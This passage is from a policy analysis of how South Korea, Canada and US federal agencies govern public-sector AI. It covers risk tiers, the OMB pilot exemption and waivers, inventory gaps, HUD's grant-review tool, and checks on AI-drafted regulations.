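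The Ministry of the Interior and Safety had proposed the six ethics principles in November 2025: public interest, transparency, safety, fairness, accountability and privacy. They came with a checklist of more than 90 items for public employees to assess their own work. The ministry meant the principles as guidelines, but it also planned training and a system for making adjustments based on the results, according to Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025).

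The ministry completed the standard in October 2026. Under its rule for high-risk uses, a person keeps the final judgement and the responsibility when AI helps to select welfare recipients, decide on permits or predict risks (김, 2026, *공공 AI가 복지·인허가 판단해도 최종 책임은 '사람'…윤리기준 확정*). Canada has a similar rule, but only from level III upwards.

One official is enough to satisfy that principle, but how much one official can check depends on the task. An official handling a permit can compare the application with the legal conditions and see whether the AI has misread it. In welfare selection, the official can check the income and household of the people the AI proposes, but not of those it left out. Risk prediction is the hardest to check, because an official can correct the facts behind a forecast but can't know at the time whether the forecast is right. A trial like Colorado's is needed to show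 whether officials decide better with such forecasts.

Welfare selection may soon raise this problem on a larger scale. Reporting from a seminar on administrative law, 박 (2026), in *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야*, writes that the government has announced AI agents that would offer welfare to people who have not applied for it. One critic of Amsterdam's fraud model had suggested an algorithm of this kind. Participants at the seminar called for public AI whose decisions people can understand and challenge. But a family that the agent overlooks receives no decision to challenge. The agency would have to look for such families itself, for instance by checking a random sample of households that received no offer.

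The ministry's June 2026 guide to adopting AI on the government's shared infrastructure takes agencies through planning, budgeting, contracting, building and operation. An agency that wants an outside inspection or a trial should arrange it in the first three stages, before it spends the money and signs the contract.

### A yearly list for 1,091 institutions

South Korea's new disclosure rule covers far more bodies than Canada's directive. It requires 1,091 public institutions, including ministries, provinces, cities, districts and education offices, to report the AI services they have built, bought or subscribed to. The ministry plans to publish the first list in December 2026, with the name of each AI model and information on how the institution introduced and runs it. It will then publish a list at the end of every year.

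Listing model names is useful because if researchers find that a language model misreads certain documents, readers can see which institutions use it and may be making the same mistake. Canada's timing is better, though, because a department there must publish its assessment before launch, while a service that a Korean city starts in January may not appear on the list until December. By then it could have affected a year's worth of applicants. The list also can't show whether a service works, which the planned impact assessments are meant to do.

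The ministry has not yet put those assessments into operation. If it lets agencies score themselves, it can avoid Canada's main problems by giving the most weight to harm to people and having someone else check the low scores.

### Self-scoring and weak penalties

Graded duties make sense because experts are scarce. If every system on Canada's register needed two reviewers, departments would have to find 818 reviewers. The peer review guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Most of that effort would go into tools that pose little risk. A department also knows its own system best, so it is reasonable to let it answer the questions first.

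But the department gains from a low score. At level I it avoids a review, at level II it doesn't have to take the decision to its own head, and at level III it doesn't have to go to the Treasury Board. Peer reviewers can catch a system that scored II but belongs at level III, but not one that wrongly scored I, because level I systems aren't reviewed. Officials may also score a system too low because they honestly misjudge the risks, as some were suspected of doing in Australia's pilot of impact assessments.

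Publication helps a little, since anyone can read an assessment and object. It would be more reliable for the Treasury Board's staff, or preferably the auditor general, to pick level I assessments at random and rescore them without seeing the department's answers. About 60 would be enough for a useful result, as with the planted test files for second checkers, and this would take far less work than reviewing every system.

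Penalties are weak in both countries. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, a department that broke the rules faced whatever measure the Treasury Board considered appropriate under financial administration law. The 2024 draft has no section on consequences, although the government's general rules on compliance may still apply. South Korea's ministry described its principles as guidelines when it proposed them. A department under pressure to cut a backlog could reasonably conclude that it risks little by skipping a review.

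Making the safeguards a condition of launch would be more effective than fines, because a fined department pays with public money and may have less left for claimants. Canada's Treasury Board already has to approve level IV systems, and it could refuse to fund any system at level II or above without a published review. South Korea's ministry runs the shared infrastructure it wants agencies to build their services on, so it could require a completed impact assessment before giving access for high-risk uses. Agencies could still buy services elsewhere, but the yearly list would show which ones had.

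## United States federal agencies: required tests and the exemption for pilots

American federal agencies sort uses of AI into two levels, while Canada sorts federal AI systems into four. Uses that are "high-impact", the federal term for high-risk, need seven safeguards, and other uses need none of them. These rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21 that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They don't apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the safeguards. Like the EU's AI Act, the memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

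### What counts as high-impact

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on a person's or organisation's rights, access to housing, credit, work or critical government services, health and safety, or infrastructure and strategic assets. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including fraud detection in government services, decisions on continued benefits, face recognition, bail and federal hiring. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must publish a summary, but OMB sees the full reasoning only if it asks.

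Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Suppose a model gives a benefit claim a high fraud score, and an official opens the file and stops the payment. The agency can argue that the official relied on the file and not the score, although the score was the only reason anyone opened it. OMB accepts that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, but it also accepts that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the decision. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution considers the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is an easier question to answer.

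Agencies have already reached conflicting answers about which AI uses are high-impact. PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 federal inventory of AI uses, and one part of the Justice Department classified it as high-impact while another did not (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*). Hiring is also on OMB's list, but the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

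The 2025 memorandum replaced one from 2024 and kept much of it. OMB merged the earlier version's separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and kept its "principal basis" test. The 2024 version also required agencies to explain the risk of inequitable outcomes, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In an email published by the ACLU (2025), Charles Worthington of the Department of Veterans Affairs told colleagues that the new memo retained many of the old requirements, "but slimmed down". The annual inventory no longer includes a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement, but it has a new one about training. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, had already objected that the 2024 rules gave agencies too much leeway to opt out.

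### The seven practices and the internal reviewer

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test the system and plan how to reduce its risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely harms, costs and a reviewer's comments |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in performance, where feasible |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret and act on this system's output |
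| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Tests must reflect the results an agency expects in the real world and identify the expected benefits. The impact assessment must compare the system with the agency's existing process, as Amsterdam did when it tested its caseworkers for bias. But OMB sets no maximum error rate or minimum sample size, and it doesn't require separate results for each group of people. An agency could test a fraud model on 50 files, find it wrong on 20, and still meet the testing requirement if it planned how to reduce the risk.

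If an agency cannot examine a vendor's model, it can query the system and study the answers, or send the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method leaves the vendor to run the test, and Kuehnert and colleagues' study of the FactSheet showed that vendors' accounts of their own systems can be incomplete. Agencies should therefore run the test themselves whenever they can. If they can't, they should hold back part of the data and watch the vendor process it.

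The memorandum requires an "independent review" as part of the impact assessment, before an official signs to accept the risk. The reviewer must work within the agency and must not have helped to develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments but may overrule them. The reviewer may spot a mistake that the developers missed, but the review is still internal, because the reviewer ultimately works for the same agency head as the people who run the system. The memorandum does not require double verification for any decision.

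Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for their high-impact uses, and must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. They also need a plan for suspending a system that performs poorly, and must stop using one whose risks they cannot properly reduce. These duties are strong as written, but each agency judges for itself whether it has met them.

### A pilot that excuses an agency from safeguards

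A pilot is exempt from all seven practices if it meets four conditions:

- The programme is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- Where possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the seven practices where practicable.

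The exemption is understandable because an agency can't learn how officials react to a system without letting some of them use it, and requiring full paperwork for every small trial would discourage agencies from running any. But a pilot is usually a safeguard, and the exemption lets agencies use one to delay other safeguards. In Amsterdam, the pilot protected residents because its results led the city to drop the model. An American agency can postpone a bias test or an appeals process until a system is in general use by calling the system a pilot.

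OMB gives no figure for "limited". If an agency with a million claims a year ran a model on 5 per cent of them, the pilot would cover 50,000 people. At the error rates in the first section's example, the model would wrongly flag about 4,900 of them. Those people could lose income just as they could after full adoption, and the pilot is when the agency knows least about the model. The agency also doesn't have to define failure in advance or publish its findings. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a time limit for such tests.

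A better exemption would excuse pilots only from the practices that depend on results from real use. Amsterdam could not have known its model's error rate on new applicants before the pilot, but it could tell people how to complain. An American agency could likewise offer notice and appeals from the first day of a pilot, and set an end date and a number of cases.

Agencies can also use waivers, which are separate from the pilot exemption and can cover a system in full operation. The chief AI officer may waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and can't delegate the decision. Agencies have to report waivers to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of each. They don't have to publish pilot certifications,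 so the public can learn of a waiver more easily than of a pilot.

The chief AI officer who grants these exemptions is also responsible for promoting AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (January 2025) found that 89 per cent of the chief AI officers agencies had named also held another post, such as chief information officer. The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer has broader powers. A directive in force since September 2026 lets that officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, even its prohibitions, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objects that the directive requires no independent review, no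 notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date.

### What the inventories showed after the deadline

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tally of OMB's file, reports 3,611 AI uses in the consolidated inventory for 2025, not counting those of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

| | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| All reported uses | 3,611 |
| Pilots of any kind | 440 |
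| High-impact uses | 445 |
| High-impact, impact assessment completed | 37 |
| High-impact, independent review completed | 37 |
| High-impact, appeal process established | 16 |

Agencies left the safeguard questions blank for about 317 of the 445 high-impact uses. Some of these blanks may have been allowed, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed uses. Das and colleagues report that 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9 per cent, had no answer about potential impacts, which means that about 227 uses were deployed and the other 218 were pilots, not yet in use or retired. Even if agencies left the question on impact assessments blank for all 218, about 99 of the blanks were for deployed systems. At most 16 per cent of the deployed systems had a completed assessment on record.

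Veterans Affairs was responsible for 94 of the 102 missing answers on impacts. After the deadline, it filled in the safeguards for most of its uses and moved the others to categories that do not require them. The consolidated file therefore understates what agencies had done by the summer. The inventory also has no field for waivers, so counting them requires collecting the summaries from each agency's website.

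FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports on how 28 agencies responded to the deadline. Some, including the Labor Department and NASA, complied. Others reclassified some of their uses, and a few seem to have missed it.

Agencies often lowered a use's rating without explaining why, though a lower rating can be an honest correction. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had rated rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 with their 2025 entries. Agencies still rated 228 of them high-impact and moved 44 out of the top category. Sixteen went to a category for uses that are presumed high-impact but judged not to be, which requires a written reason. The other 28 went to "not high-impact", which doesn't require one, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of them. The Justice Department gave the same sentence as its reason for all 32 of its entries in the category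 that requires one.

An agency can also relabel a working system as a pilot. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a tool that captures and analyses licence plates since September 2025. In July 2026, three months after the deadline, it moved the tool back to pilot status and removed every safeguard entry, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The earlier entries had read only "in-progress". The agency may have reduced the programme enough to qualify as a pilot, but it published no reason for the change. A rule would prevent this abuse if it required agencies to stop a system that has been in full operation and certify a new trial with an end date before making it a pilot again.

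Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within and also report to Congress, can find AI uses that an agency's inventory omits. One examined the Small Business Administration, which had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers told the inspector general that it was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and fraud detection is on OMB's list. The agency had also not convened its AI governance board. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

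The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Small Business Administration did not report its AI uses consistently. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a later report, from September 2026, which found that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials had not yet assessed the risks of some of the agency's hundreds of AI uses.

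### Checking every payment from a housing grant

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sends about $77 billion a year to grant recipients, such as local governments and charities. Its acting finance chief, Irving Dennis, told senators in July 2026 that the department doesn't know how recipients spend the money. He plans to have AI collect the invoice or contract behind every payment a recipient makes to a supplier. Bracken (2026) reports in *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* that Dennis called a pilot with ten recipients a "great success" and was working towards a launch on 30 September.

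Whether the tool is high-impact depends on what HUD does with a flag. The definition covers organisations as well as people, and OMB presumes that detecting fraud in government services is high-impact. If a flag can lead HUD to withhold money from a homeless shelter, the safest reading is that the safeguards apply. That remains the safest reading even if an official reads the invoice and decides, because in a payment-by-payment search across $77 billion in grants, officials will mostly see what the tool selects.

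The pilot exemption might have covered the trial with ten recipients if the chief AI officer certified it. It can't cover a tool that reviews every recipient's payments, because that tool is no longer limited in scale. Before launch, HUD would therefore need to complete the tests, the impact assessment and the internal review, and give recipients a way to challenge mistakes. When Bracken checked, neither part of HUD's inventory had an entry matching the tool, though a source at HUD said the department was updating the list.

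Ten recipients are also too few to justify much confidence. Even if HUD had picked them at random and none had any trouble, the tool could still cause trouble for up to about a quarter of all recipients, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A pilot should include enough small charities to measure the burden on them, because housing experts worry that these charities can't afford to contest the AI's errors. Suppose a shelter makes 600 payments a year and the tool wrongly queries 2 per cent of them. If each query takes three hours to answer, the shelter's bookkeeper loses 36 hours, nearly a working week, which a large city could absorb easily.

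HUD could have learned more from a shadow test on payments that human auditors had already examined. The test could have measured how many improper payments the tool found and how many proper ones it flagged, without bothering any recipient. For live cases, one official could handle requests for a missing invoice. Before HUD freezes a grant, a second official should check the case without knowing the first official's conclusion or the tool's result.

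### Rules drafted by a machine

The memorandum is less clear about AI that drafts regulations. It covers the Transportation Department's plan to have Gemini write draft rules, and an effect on health and safety can make a use high-impact. But drafting rules is not on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the department doesn't have to explain a decision not to treat it as such. Gemini's output is plainly a principal basis for a rule if staff only proofread it, but probably not if they work out the requirements themselves and use Gemini for wording. The case for treating the use as high-impact therefore gets stronger as the human check gets weaker.

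The public may never see that judgement. OMB lets agencies report "first drafts of documents" collectively, as one common use of commercial AI, unless they consider the use high-impact. A department could therefore report using AI to draft a pipeline safety rule and a routine staff memo under the same heading. After the April deadline, FedScoop listed Transportation among the departments that had neither answered its questions nor posted an updated inventory.

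Outside inspection and pilots are also less useful here than in welfare. Inspectors can examine how a department uses Gemini, but good results on past drafts don't show that the next one is sound. Officials running a pilot can count mistakes in benefit claims within weeks, but a mistake in a safety rule may not cause an accident for years. The main safeguard is therefore to have experts check each draft.

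Suppose a draft requires operators to inspect gas pipelines every seven years and cites a study in support. The study might not exist, like some of those in Deloitte's report to the Australian government, or it might concern a different kind of pipe. A good check could follow these steps:

1. Before reading the draft, a lawyer lists what the statute requires and an engineer writes down what the evidence supports.
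2. Each compares their notes with the draft and opens every source it cites in their field.
3. A second lawyer and a second engineer repeat the check on the provisions that could injure people, without seeing the first pair's comments.
4. The department publishes which parts AI drafted, so that people who comment on the proposed rule know where to look.

One lawyer and one engineer would not be double verification, because each would be the only person checking their own field. The extra work is manageable for important rules. If a draft contains 200 claims and citations and each takes ten minutes to check, one complete check takes about 33 hours and two take 67. Four people working in parallel could finish within a week, which fits even the department's 30-day target. The department could test its checkers by planting a few known errors in old drafts and counting how many they find.

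If AI marks an existing regulation as unnecessary, an expert has to find out which accidents or frauds the regulation has prevented, which is hard to tell from its text. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested that AI could also compare policy documents with the president's intentions, according to FedScoop. The health department already reports tools that look for grants and job descriptions in conflict with executive orders. A reviewer can check whether a grant mentions a forbidden subject, but a lawyer has to judge whether the order lawfully applies to the grant.

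### The case for speed

The administration argues that slow approval also harms the public. OMB wants agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", and the impact assessment it requires must cover the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it. That is fair, because a backlog can keep disabled people waiting for benefits they are entitled to. Ueland adds that purchasing and security reviews often take so long that agencies get outdated technology, and he wants AI to free staff for questions that need a person. Because models improve within months, a two-year approval process could leave an agency testing a product that is no longer sold.

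Critics reply that agencies fall short even of the administration's own rules. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met the administration's minimal standards for transparency about AI. CDT's review of the first year found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" (CDT, 2026). The critics have the better argument about high-impact uses, which are only 12 per cent of the inventory. Agencies could approve the other 88 per cent quickly and still have time to test high-impact systems, such as one that can stop a pension.

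State agencies don't have to follow the memorandum, so it would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS and doesn't cover the tools states now use to catch food stamp errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on "untested" systems because federal penalties for payment errors are coming. The federal government is pushing states towards AI without requiring the tests it expects of its own agencies. Congress or the Agriculture Department could require states to run a shadow test and publish error rates in order to receive federal money for these tools.

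### Who could do the audits

Some proposals for outside audits, such as the one in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, rely on GAO and the inspectors general. This seems manageable, judging by the inventory. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security have 384 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 86 per cent, so AI specialists in three inspector general offices could cover most of them. Auditing a random fifth of the 227 deployed systems each year would mean about 45 audits. Auditors should also sample uses that agencies rated low-impact, since the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot would not have appeared on a list of high-impact ones.

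Specialists are scarce, however. Officials at some agencies told GAO they had trouble finding data scientists even to evaluate contractors' proposals. Auditors would have to compete for the same people, so a team shared by several inspectors general makes more sense than a small one in every agency.

Auditors also need access to agency records. GAO tried to check whether six agencies had protected their data when they let the cost-cutting team known as DOGE into their systems. Agencies withheld records, and two disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That dispute concerned data security, but an agency could obstruct an AI audit in the same way. Congress could require agencies to hand over test results, logs and pilot certifications within a fixed time, and OMB could refuse to let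 a high-impact system continue if its agency doesn't comply.

Das and colleagues propose improvements to the inventory that would make audits easier. Each system would keep a permanent identifier, and agencies would explain every change of category and distinguish missing answers from answers that weren't required. The researchers had to match entries by title and description, partly by hand, to track systems from one year to the next. With permanent identifiers, an auditor could start with the systems that had lost their safeguards.
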